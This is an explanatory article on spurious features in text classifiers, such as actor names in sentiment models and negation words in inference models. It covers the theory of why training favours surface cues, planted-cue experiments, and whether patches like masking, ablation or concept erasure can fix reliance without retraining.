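# Spurious features in text classifiers, and whether patches can remove them without retraining

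## What a spurious feature is and what counts as a patch

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review. Developers train a model to do this by adjusting its weights, the numbers inside it, until its labels agree with those on many labelled examples. The model can learn to use any property of the text that helps predict the label, even an irrelevant one. If most training reviews that mention a certain actor are favourable, the classifier may label a scathing review positive because it contains the actor's name.

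A spurious feature, or cue, is a property of the text that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of what the classifier is meant to detect. In a safety filter, the cue may be a trigger word, which is a word common in attacks or harmful requests that makes the filter flag harmless text. For example, "ignore the typos" can trip a filter for malicious prompts. A developer who discovers this fault in a finished classifier can retrain it, which means fitting some or all of the weights again on task examples. The developer may hope to avoid that work with a patch, which is a change that targets one known fault without retraining.

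Statistics alone cannot settle which features are spurious. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) imagines reviewers who like pizza, so that in "the pizza was amazing" both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive labels. Replacing "amazing" with "greasy" flips the label, but replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually doesn't. Eisenstein argues that any meaningful definition of spuriousness requires knowledge of the task to distinguish the two words. This knowledge is easy to state for film reviews, where changing the cast should not change the sentiment, even if popular actors tend to appear in popular films.

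Negation words are a harder case. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) sorts features by two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature would change the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to a text without it would produce the label. A director's name in a review scores low on both. The word "not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A classifier has to take "not" into account to do this task, but it also needs the rest of the text. So a fix should remove all the influence of a director's name, but only the excess influence of "not".

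### From text to label

The simplest classifiers give every word a weight and add the weights up. Suppose a sentiment model has learned −2 for "dull", +3 for an actor's name and 0 for everything else in a short review. The review scores −2 + 3 = +1. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), turns a score s into a probability that the review is positive, which is 0.73 here. Replacing the name with one whose weight is 0 doesn't change the opinion in the review, but it lowers the score to −2 and the probability to 0.12.

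Reliance is how much the classifier's output changes when only the cue changes. In this example, the name changes the score by 3 points and the probability by 0.61. The score is the steadier measure. In a glowing review whose other words add up to +3, the name still adds 3 points to the score but raises the probability only from 0.95 to 0.998, so someone looking at probabilities might conclude that the name hardly matters.

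This model is easy to repair because setting the name's weight to 0 removes the name's effect on every review without changing how any other word counts.

Most current text classifiers are transformers, and they offer no such weight. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises the vectors. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another, so that the vector for "dull" can take account of a "not" before it. Feed-forward blocks transform the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the result as a running total:

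vector after layer L = starting vector + everything the heads and blocks have added in layers 1 to L

The last layer multiplies the final vector by a set of weights for each label, and the label with the highest score wins.

The final score is therefore still a sum, as in the toy model, but its terms come from heads and blocks that process every word, and no part of the network corresponds to the +3. The last layer's weights apply to entries of a vector, and single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. A name may also split into fragments that other words share. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) traced the influence of actor names through a transformer and found that it passed through feed-forward blocks and several late attention heads. They warn that other heads can compensate when someone switches those heads off.

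### How overall accuracy hides the fault

Take 1,000 test reviews in which an actor's name goes along with praise nine times out of ten.

| | Name present | Name absent |
|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 450 | 50 |
| Negative reviews | 50 | 450 |

In a set of 1,000 reviews, a classifier that answers "positive" whenever a particular name appears, and "negative" otherwise, labels 900 correctly. Its accuracy is 90%, even though it ignores the opinions in the reviews. It mislabels all 50 positive reviews without the name and all 50 negative reviews with it. Worst-group accuracy reveals this failure. It is the lowest accuracy among the groups formed by combining each label with the presence or absence of the cue, and in this example it is zero. A classifier that judged the opinions and got 85% right in every group would have lower overall accuracy but be far more useful.

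Real models show a milder version. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained BERT, an early transformer, on MultiNLI, a large inference dataset. They split the examples into six groups, based on which of three labels each example had and whether it contained words such as "never" and "nothing". Test accuracy averaged 82.5% but was only 65.7% in the worst group. The smallest group held 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples, so errors on such examples barely change the average.

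Worst-group accuracy can also mislead, because a group can be difficult for reasons unrelated to the cue. Joshi and colleagues tested the transformer RoBERTa on sentence pairs that share most of their words although the second sentence does not follow from the first. It classified 93.6% of such pairs correctly when they came from MultiNLI and 56.2% when they came from HANS, a challenge set full of passives and other constructions that are rare in MultiNLI. Word overlap was high in both sets, so much of the gap may reflect unfamiliar grammar.

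### Correlated, encoded, used

Discussions of spurious features often confuse three claims. The first is that a cue correlates with the label, which is a fact about the dataset. The second is that a model encodes the cue, meaning that an observer can tell from its internal vectors whether the text contained the cue. The third, and the only one that amounts to reliance, is that the model uses the cue, meaning that its output changes when the cue does.

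A feature can correlate strongly with a label without the classifier using it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) examined MultiNLI pairs in which the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second "never" or "no". The odds of the label "contradiction" were ten times as high for these pairs as for the rest, yet neither BERT nor RoBERTa passed the paper's test for using the pattern. BERT did use three other cues that RoBERTa did not. Both models had trained on the same data, so the dataset alone could not have predicted this difference.

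Finding that a model encodes a feature is also weak evidence that the model uses it. Researchers usually test for encoding with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's internal vectors. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes recovered a property well above chance even when it occurred in the data as random noise. Barez and colleagues accept a successful probe as evidence that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Joshi and colleagues retrained RoBERTa on data in which word overlap no longer predicted the label, and a probe could still detect overlap with 91.5% accuracy, compared with 90.5% before. Representing overlap is useful for comparing two sentences, so detecting the cue inside a repaired model does not show that the repair failed.

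The inference is safer in the other direction, because a model cannot use a property that no sufficiently powerful classifier could recover from its vectors (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023, *LEACE*). The condition about power matters because many erasure methods guarantee only that linear classifiers will fail.

To show that a classifier uses a feature, one has to change the text and observe the output. The basic tool is a counterfactual pair, two texts that differ in one chosen respect. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes invariance tests, which change something irrelevant to the label, from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should flip it. In the actor's name example, an invariance pair swaps the name and keeps the opinion, while a sensitivity pair keeps the name and changes "dull" to "gripping".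 Both tests are necessary because a classifier that labels everything negative would pass every invariance test.

In ordinary data, nobody knows how strong a cue's effect should be, so experimenters use a planted feature, a cue they insert into the training data at a chosen frequency. Joshi and colleagues, for instance, added "!!" to inference examples so that it appeared in a quarter of them, and 90% of the examples with "!!" were labelled "neutral". Others use a nonce word, an invented word such as "wug". It has no prior meaning for the model, so any effect it has must come from the experiment.

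### The range of fixes

*Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) sorts most known remedies by whether they change the training data, the model's learned representations or the training procedure. Developers can also intervene after a classifier has been trained, at several depths in the model.

Some patches change only the model's input or output. A rule overrides the output whenever the text matches some condition. Masking replaces the cue with a placeholder before the text reaches the model, and a written instruction adds a sentence about how to treat the cue. Other patches act on the model's activations, the vectors it computes while processing a text. Ablation switches off part of the model, usually by setting its output to zero or to an average. Concept erasure removes the directions in the activations that can be used to predict a given property.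 In the simplest version, a probe finds a direction w, and erasure replaces each activation vector h with h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w, which has no component along w. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents an activation vector as a few active features. People can interpret many of these features, so a developer can choose one and reduce its strength.

Retraining goes further than these methods, and can change either the last layer alone or the whole model. Retraining the whole model often involves adding new examples, such as matched negatives, which are harmless texts made to share the surface properties of harmful ones.

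| Fix | What it changes | Task labels | Must someone know the cue? | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Output | No | Yes | None |
| Masking | Input | No | Yes | None |
| Written instruction | Input | Not for each new instruction | Yes | Sometimes an earlier stage that teaches the model to follow instructions |
| Ablation | Activations | No, though finding the right part takes test texts | Usually | None |
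| Concept erasure | Activations | No, but labels for the cue | Yes | Fitting the eraser |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations | No | Someone must recognise the feature | A second network |
| Last-layer retraining | Last layer | Yes | Usually | Last layer only |
| Full retraining | All weights | Yes | Usually | Everything |

Some patches need no training when they are applied but depend on training done beforehand. *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2022) describes a way for developers to correct a model with sentences of the form "if c, then q". One added component estimates whether condition c holds for the text, and another determines what q implies for the label. Both components first need an extra round of training on synthetic labelled examples. After that, developers can add or delete patches without changing the model's weights. A fair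 comparison with retraining has to include that extra round.

Erasure has a similar hidden requirement. He, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that fitting any eraser requires examples labelled for the property to erase. These are not task labels, but someone still has to produce them. A text search is enough to label examples for a listed word, but people may have to read the texts to label a vaguer cue, such as a sarcastic tone.

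Last-layer retraining usually requires both kinds of label. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, refit the layer on a small set with groups of equal size, and building such a set requires knowing which texts contain the cue. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) states that most methods assume the cue has been marked in at least part of the data. Some methods avoid the need to identify a cue by giving extra weight to the training examples that a first model got wrong. Ravuru and Srivastava instead have a language model propose cues as small executable tests, which are then used to sort the examples into groups.

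### When a fix has worked

A successful fix passes three tests: reliance falls, ordinary accuracy holds, and the repair extends to variants of the cue.

A patch has to reduce the model's reliance on the spurious feature, as measured on counterfactual pairs. Checking that the labels are correct is not enough. Suppose a patch to the toy model cuts the name's weight from +3 to +1. The review with "dull" now scores −1 and gets the right label. But a mildly negative review that scores −0.5 without the name scores +0.5 with it, so adding the name still flips the label.

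Ordinary accuracy needs a more careful definition, because a cue does help on test data where the correlation persists. A model that stops using the cue may lose a few points for good reasons, like the classifier above that scored 85% in every group. Accuracy on texts without the cue is a better measure of a patch's unintended harm, as is accuracy on texts where the same words do carry meaning. Joshi and colleagues mention the review sentence "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic", where only the film's title conveys the opinion. A patch that masks the title everywhere would remove the sentiment from that sentence.

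Narrow repairs tend to fail on variants of the spurious feature. A rule that looks for an actor's full name misses the surname alone, a misspelling, a nickname and the name of the character the actor always plays. Even in the linear model, deleting one word's weight leaves the weights of these other words in place. Murty and colleagues required patches to handle variants in their controlled tests. A patch about food described as weird had to change the label of a review complaining of weird pizza without affecting a review about a weird waiter.

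## Theory: why training favours surface words

A classifier can only learn to rely on a surface word if the word predicts the label in its training data. Many words do, because the people who write and label the data have habits. For instance, crowdworkers writing contradictions for inference datasets tended to negate the first sentence, so words like "not" became correlated with the contradiction label. Classifiers trained on such data learn to rely on these words, often even when the text also contains better evidence for the label.

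### How datasets acquire cues

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that in a task that requires full understanding of language, no single word should carry any information about the label. "Amazing" usually accompanies praise in film reviews, but it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a competent reader judges the sentence as a whole. With two labels, this strict assumption means that each label should occur in exactly half of the texts that contain a given word. The paper calls a task with this property a competency problem.

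Real datasets depart from it, and Gardner and colleagues model the departure as selective discarding. An annotator draws an example from an unbiased source. If the example combines a certain word with the less expected label, the annotator throws it away with probability r and draws again. Half of the examples with the word carry the expected label, and all of those survive. Of the other half, only a fraction 1 − r survives. The share of surviving examples with the expected label is therefore

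p = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

An annotator who discards about 21% of the unexpected examples raises this share from 50% to 56%. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the model approximates the outcome of many biases, not that annotators work this way.

To find the affected words, they compare the observed share p̂ with the unbiased share p₀, given n occurrences of the word:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

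For example, a word might have one label in 56% of cases when the expected share is 50%. At n = 100, the denominator is 0.05, so z = 0.06/0.05 = 1.2, which chance could easily produce. At n = 1,000, the denominator falls to 0.0158 and z rises to 3.8, which chance would produce less than once in 10,000 tries. Collecting more data in the same way leaves the share at 56% but makes the pattern easier for both a statistician and a learning algorithm to detect.

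Testing thousands of words requires a stricter threshold, since some will score highly by chance. Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words in SNLI, a large inference dataset, with a correction that puts the threshold at a z of about 5. The 56% word would pass it after roughly 1,700 occurrences. Very many words in SNLI passed, including bland ones such as "for" and "to". Far fewer passed in a random sample of about a quarter of the dataset.

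Models learn some of these weak correlations. Gardner and colleagues fed single words to ALBERT, a transformer trained on SNLI, and compared the 50 words with the highest z for each label against the 50 with the lowest. The high-z words raised the average probability of their label by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE, an inference dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI, RoBERTa showed a difference of only 2.2 points for entailment. One-word inputs are very unnatural, so these figures may not carry over to whole sentences. Ravuru and Srivastava also found that models ignore some strongly correlated cues, so a high z identifies a word the model might use but doesn't show that it does.

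Hiring more annotators helps if their habits differ, because their biases then partly cancel out. It doesn't help with habits they share, such as those that come from being given the same instructions.

### A small case worked in full

These correlations matter because training doesn't always settle on the best feature available. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) show that this happens even in a task where the right feature is perfectly reliable and easy to use.

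Their simplest case translates readily into film reviews. Let y be +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. One feature, the opinion, equals y in every review. Another, an actor's name, equals y in 90% of them. The classifier computes

score = a × opinion + s × name

and training starts with both weights at zero. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, a number that measures how bad the scores are. Here the loss on a review is e^(−y × score), which is large when the score has the wrong sign and close to zero when it is strongly right.

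Write u = a + s for the score in favour of the correct label when the name agrees with the opinion, and v = a − s when it disagrees. The average loss is 0.9e^(−u) + 0.1e^(−v), and with very small steps the weights grow at these rates:

- opinion: da/dt = 0.9e^(−u) + 0.1e^(−v)
- name: ds/dt = 0.9e^(−u) − 0.1e^(−v)

At the start both exponentials equal 1, so the opinion weight a initially grows at a rate of 1 and the name weight s at a rate of 0.8. The name's rate is 2p − 1, where p is the share of reviews in which the name agrees with the label, here 0.9. Adding the two equations gives du/dt = 1.8e^(−u) for u = a + s, and subtracting them gives dv/dt = 0.2e^(−v) for v = a − s. The solutions are u = ln(1 + 1.8t) and v = ln(1 + 0.2t), from which a = (u + v)/2 and s = (u − v)/2.

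| Training time t | Opinion weight a | Name weight s | s/a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 8.70 | 1.10 | 0.13 |

The name weight levels off at ½ ln(0.9/0.1) = 1.10 and stays there. Its relative importance shrinks only because the opinion weight keeps growing, but slowly, so training a hundred times longer, from t = 100 to t = 10,000, only halves the ratio of the name weight to the opinion weight.

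This classifier labels every training review correctly, including those where the name points to the wrong label, so its worst-group accuracy is 100%. But it still relies on the name, since changing the name feature from −1 to +1 shifts the score by 2s, or about 2.2 points at the end of training. This can cause errors on texts milder than the training reviews. If a lukewarm review has an opinion value of 0.2, then at t = 100 the opinion contributes 0.82 to the score and the name contributes 1.08, so the label follows the name even when the opinion points the other way.

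This happens because every review affects the weights equally at first, so the early steps teach the model to use anything that correlates with the label. Once the scores are right, the loss is close to zero and later steps do little to undo this. To test whether the effect also occurs in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built image datasets in which a cue did not predict the label, then duplicated the images where the cue agreed with the label until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Although the duplicates added nothing new, networks trained on them relied more on the cue.

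With unlimited time, gradient descent on separable data like this approaches the max-margin classifier, the one with the smallest weights that still gets every example right by a margin of at least 1. In the four-point case that classifier ignores the name. In realistic data it doesn't, because fitting more examples takes larger weights. It is cheaper to let the cue handle the majority and use the real features only for the exceptions. Let R be the size of the weights needed to fit the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed to fit everything without the cue. Leaving out some small constants, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that

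1 − 2√R ≤ cue weight ≤ 1/R − 1

If R = 0.04, the cue weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the cue then subtracts at least 1.2 from a margin of about 1, which is enough to flip the predicted label. If R = 0.9, the cue weight is at most 0.11. Longer training therefore does not always fix reliance on the cue, even in a linear model.

### How easy features crowd out better ones

In the worked case, the classifier can extract the opinion as easily as the name. In real text, the opinion is much harder to extract, because a transformer has the identity of each word from the start but can represent sarcasm or negation only after later layers have combined several words.

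In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. One threshold separates the labels for a simple feature, while the labels for a complex one alternate in bands along a line, and seven bands need six pieces. In one experiment, the simple feature could predict at most 95% of labels, while each of many seven-band features could predict all of them. The networks used only the simple feature and reached about 95% test accuracy, which fell to 50% when the researchers scrambled that feature.

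The networks could learn the better features, since they reached 100% when trained on the same amount of data without the simple feature. Searching over training settings such as learning rate and batch size did not help. This tendency of training to settle on simple functions is called simplicity bias, and many researchers had credited it with making neural networks generalise well. Shah and colleagues used synthetic data and images, so applying their findings to text is an inference, though a natural one if single words are the simple features.

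Gradient starvation explains how an easy feature can block a harder one. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. Under the usual logistic loss, each example influences the weights in proportion to 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the correct label. This factor is 0.5 when the model gives two labels equal probability. If a cue alone gives the correct label a logit of 4, the factor drops to 0.018, about 1/28 of that value. The model then learns almost nothing from the example's other features, even a plain statement of opinion.

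The effect is milder in the film-review case. The opinion is equally reliable in all three settings, but its weight after t = 100 is 4.62 if the name is uninformative, 4.12 if the name agrees with the label in 90% of reviews, and 3.20 if it agrees in 99%.

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, formally define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens between two linked features of unequal strength. The proof treats the network as approximately linear and covers only two labels, although their experiments go further. In one, they moved the training points slightly so that a straight line could just separate the two classes. A network with 500 hidden units then classified the points by one axis alone, and neither longer training nor several standard remedies changed this. Their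 own remedy penalises large output scores so that examples keep their influence, but it acts during training and so can't serve as a patch.

Starvation isn't always harmful. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that if the dominant feature remains reliable after training, ignoring weaker ones can prevent overfitting.

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) confirm the central claim under more realistic assumptions. They analyse a two-layer network trained by ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights on small batches of examples. The correct label depends on whether two inputs match, a rule known as XOR, and neither input alone predicts the label. A third input is a simple cue. The network learns the cue first, at an exponential rate, which suppresses the XOR rule. When exceptions to the cue are rare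 enough, accuracy approaches 100% on examples that follow the cue and 0% on the exceptions, even with enough data to learn XOR if the cue were absent. LaBonte and Muthukumar also have preliminary evidence that, with a fixed share of exceptions, the network eventually learns XOR but keeps the cue.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives another theorem, with a condition for an approximately linear network to learn the cue before the real feature: β_s(2α − 1) > β_c. The left side is the cue's term and the right side is the real feature's. The factor 2α − 1 has the same form as the 2p − 1 in the film-review case.

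*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) corrects simpler accounts by treating learning as compression. In this view, a more complicated rule is worth learning only if it shortens the description of the labels by more than its own extra length. Suppose the correct rule takes 2,000 more bits to state than a cue that is right 90% of the time. The cue leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty per example, so the correct rule gives the shorter total description after about 4,300 examples. If the cue is right 99% of the time, it takes about 25,000 examples. Larger datasets can therefore push a network away from a shortcut, even though they make more cue words detectable. Kasetty and colleagues also identify conditions where limiting the data helps instead, by keeping a network from learning complex but unreliable cues.

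The training algorithm also matters. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares SGD with Muon, an algorithm that learns features at more even speeds, on images of digits with a misleading pixel. SGD did better than Muon when the pixel was faint and worse when it was bright, so simplicity bias helps when the real feature is the dominant one. But changing the algorithm may not remove the bias entirely. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that networks with random weights already favour simple functions because of their activation functions.

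Much of this theory also depends on how "feature" is defined. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) observe that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because they lacked a general definition. They give one, but only for networks with a single hidden layer. No theorem here covers a full transformer applied to ordinary prose.

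### The dispute over the word "spurious"

Gardner and colleagues count every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious, including the one between "amazing" and praise. Eisenstein uses a grammar that produces sentences such as "the pizza is great" and "the pizza isn't disappointing" to show how demanding this standard is. Suppose reviewers express praise as "is great" 90% of the time and "isn't disappointing" otherwise, and express criticism as "is disappointing" 90% of the time and "isn't great" otherwise. "Isn't" is then uninformative, but "great" accompanies praise nine times out of ten. Reviewers would have to write "isn't disappointing" exactly as often as "is great" to make both words uninformative, and their preference for "is great" is not what people normally mean by a bias.

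Even in that odd corpus, replacing "great" with "disappointing" would reverse the meaning of every sentence. So a word can matter even if it is uninformative on its own. Eisenstein concludes that repairs should target words like "pizza" that are informative but don't matter.

Gardner and colleagues reasonably answer that they are describing a test of understanding. They accept that "amazing" helps classify ordinary reviews. But a classifier that depends on it succeeds because negation and sarcasm are fairly rare, and their frequency may differ in the next batch of text. Eisenstein agrees that frequencies change between sources more readily than word meanings do. The strict standard makes sense for building a hard test set, but developers who used it to repair a classifier would have to delete most words of praise.

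Negation fits neither account well, because "not" matters to the label but classifiers still rely on it too heavily. Eisenstein concedes that neither criterion can justify treating "isn't" differently from "great". Joshi and colleagues address such cases by distinguishing irrelevant features from those that are necessary but insufficient. In their view, "not" forms a composite feature with the words around it, and the classifier fails because it hasn't learned the rarer composites, such as double negation.

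One objection is that context can override almost any phrase, so nearly every feature in language counts as insufficient. Joshi and colleagues admit this, and also that measuring the two probabilities requires people to relabel altered texts. They reply that the categories come in degrees and that knowledge of the task is usually enough to place a feature. For example, most people could put a director's name and the word "not" in different categories without running an experiment.

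Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, attack the idea of removing correlations by adding or filtering examples. Their smallest example has four training texts:

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word appears once with each label, so the set meets Gardner and colleagues' standard. A model can still memorise the four pairs, including that "very good" is positive, and then mislabel "not very good". Balancing pairs of words as well would prevent that, but every pair would then have to appear equally often with both labels, leaving nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky say it is an open question whether any intermediate amount of balancing can remove all spurious correlations and keep the useful signal.

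Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that removing all spurious correlations is desirable. People rely on default assumptions, such as that an elephant is taller than a zebra, when a text leaves something unsaid. A model trained on perfectly balanced data would have no such defaults. They would rather train models on richer contexts, including negation and sarcasm, and let them abstain. They gave a RoBERTa sentiment model the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which doesn't reveal whether the surprise was pleasant. The model classified it as positive with 99.99% confidence.

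The argument against complete balancing is convincing, but developers rarely attempt that. Balancing reviews by actor removes one correlation that the task doesn't need and leaves the signal from "not bad" intact. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that partial balancing improves generalisation, and they make an exception for social stereotypes, where developers want to avoid default assumptions. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) raises a more practical concern, arguing that simplicity bias can harm some groups even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because one group's examples are harder to learn.

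### What the theory predicts for patches

The theory predicts that a patch can delete an irrelevant feature, such as the actor's name, without hurting performance on the task. A necessary but insufficient feature needs a finer correction.

Consider a sentiment model that gives "good" +1 and "bad" −1 and correctly reverses the sign after "not". Because "not" was more common in negative training reviews, the model also subtracts 1.5 whenever "not" appears.

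| Text | Correct label | Original score | "Not" deleted | Only the penalty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | positive | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| bad | negative | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| not good | negative | −2.5 | +1 | −1 |
| not bad | positive | −0.5 | −1 | +1 |

The original model makes one mistake. Deleting "not" results in two mistakes, while removing the penalty results in none. The right patch therefore changes how much "not" counts in each context.

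Joshi and colleagues' experiments support the contrast. They trained RoBERTa on balanced data and then applied many rounds of concept erasure to its vectors. Erasing the planted "!!" had little effect on inference accuracy. Erasing word overlap sharply reduced accuracy on the hardest group, pairs with high overlap and no entailment. This happened at around 300 rounds, just as a linear probe stopped detecting overlap.

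Balancing the training data produced a similar split. A model trained only on examples with "!!", or only on examples without it, did about equally well on both kinds. Models trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones, even though overlap did not predict the label in their training data. The two groups require different knowledge, since a model may need to know that "whole week" and "entire week" mean the same for a high-overlap pair, and that northern Canada is cold for a low-overlap one. Joshi and colleagues infer that necessary features require balanced data plus either more examples of the rare combinations or larger models.

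Starvation means that deleting even an irrelevant cue helps only if the model has learned something better to use in its place. The film-review classifier had done so, but Shah and colleagues' networks had not, and could only guess without their simple feature. Retraining only the last layer depends on the same condition, since it can only reweight features the network has already learned. According to LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis, a network is least likely to have learned a better feature when the training data contain almost no exceptions to the cue.

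## Experiments with planted and invented words

The theory explains how training can lead a classifier to rely on a cue, but not how much a particular transformer relies on a particular word. This is hard to measure in ordinary data. Popular actors tend to appear in better films, and their fans may write in a different style, so a model that favours reviews of those films could be responding to the actors' names, the films' quality or the reviewers' style.

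When experimenters plant an arbitrarily chosen word in the training texts, they know that any link between the word and a label is spurious. They can also train a control model on the same texts without the word, and use it to judge patches, since a perfect patch would make the first model behave like the control. By varying how many examples contain the word, they can find how few it takes to make a model rely on it. An invented word gives them more control than a real one such as an actor's name, which may already have good or bad associations from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of general text.

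Most of these experiments follow the same steps:

1. Choose a cue that has nothing to do with the task.
2. Tie it to a label at a set frequency, the share of training texts that contain it, and a set purity, the share of those texts that have the chosen label. In 25,000 reviews, a frequency of 0.4% and a purity of 90% put the name in 100 reviews, 90 of them positive.
3. Train the classifier in the usual way, ideally alongside a control model trained without the cue.
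4. Make several versions of each test text that differ only in the cue, and compare the classifier's answers.

Experimenters can make an inserted name predict the label in two ways. If they insert the name only into reviews that are already positive, the opinion in each review still predicts the label. If they insert it into random reviews and change the labels to match, the name is the only reliable guide to the label in those reviews. Reliance on the name is more surprising in the first case, because the model could use the opinion instead.

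### Actor names at increasing doses

Eshuijs and colleagues used the first method. They took a large public collection of film reviews, used software to find the actors' names, and turned the reviews into templates in which each name could be replaced with that of another actor of the same gender. They kept two sentences from each review, around an actor's name where possible, which gave them 24,862 training reviews, half positive and half negative. They then chose one actor to appear in positive reviews and another to appear in negative ones, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to label the reviews.

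The test set contained about 10,000 other reviews, each in three versions: one with its original name, one with the name tied to praise and one with the name tied to criticism. The table gives the share of test reviews classified correctly when each planted name appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews, always with the same label. The figures are averages over four training runs, each with a different pair of actors.

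| Test reviews | Name tied to praise | Original name | Name tied to criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

The misleading name lowered accuracy by 30 points on positive reviews and 36 on negative ones, a mean drop of 33. Names that matched the opinion raised accuracy by 13 and 17 points, so a test set with the same correlation as the training data would have given the model a higher score for relying on the names.

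Planting an actor's name in very few reviews was enough to affect the classifier. Eshuijs and colleagues give a count of 72 reviews, which implies a frequency of 0.3%, though they write 0.03% in one place. In one trained model, they compared the name tied to negative reviews with random names of the same length and gender. Accuracy on positive reviews was 83.1% with the random names and 63.5% with the planted one, so replacing the original actor's name does not by itself explain the drop.

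Their results for individual runs show how the effect grows with the dose. The next table covers negative reviews. Its middle columns show averages over the four runs, and the last column shows the smallest and largest drop in any run.

| Frequency of the name in training | Correct with original name | Correct with name tied to praise | Range of drops, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 75.5% | 74.8% | −2.1 to 5.5 |
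| 0.03% | 74.9% | 73.2% | −0.7 to 7.2 |
| 0.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.1 to 15.9 |
| 0.3% | 69.9% | 33.4% | 24.1 to 51.3 |
| 1% | 76.8% | 3.6% | 67.8 to 81.8 |

When 1% of the training reviews contain an actor's name, the name almost entirely determines the classifier's prediction. At 0.1%, or about 24 reviews, the average hides large differences between actors. Morgan Freeman's name caused a drop of 16 points and Cate Blanchett's a drop of 15, while Meryl Streep's and Tom Hanks's each caused a drop of less than one point. With one run per actor at each dose, chance could account for some of this. But Blanchett's name already caused a 5.5-point drop at 0.01%, when it appeared in only two or three training reviews. GPT-2 may have associated her with praise before the experiment, an uncertainty that an invented word avoids.

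The correlation doesn't have to be perfect either. At a frequency of 0.1% and a purity of 80%, misleading names still lowered accuracy by 4 points on average. Gardner and colleagues use a z-score to find suspicious words. For such a name, it would be only 0.3/√(0.25/24) = 2.9, well below the threshold of about 5 that they applied to SNLI. A developer who screened the training data with that threshold would miss a name that affects the model's answers.

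These doses may not carry over to longer texts, because a name is more prominent in a two-sentence excerpt than in a full review.

### Whether explanation methods find the cue

Most patches require knowing what the cue is. Salience methods can help people look for it by scoring each word's importance to the classifier's answer and highlighting the words by score. Different methods often highlight different words in the same text. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted cues to test which methods' highlights to trust.

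One set of experiments used invented tokens that did not occur in the data, such as #0 and #1, to build three kinds of cue. In the first, a single token determined the label. In the second, #0 or #1 determined the label only when a third token was also present. In the third, both #0 and #1 were present and their order determined the label. The second and third kinds imitate patterns such as "3 out of 10", where no single word determines the rating.

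To plant a cue, Bastings and colleagues copied random texts, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the labels to match the tokens, regardless of the texts' content. These copies made the dataset 20% larger. For the two-token cues, they also inserted single tokens into some ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that the presence of a token would not by itself mark a text as artificial.

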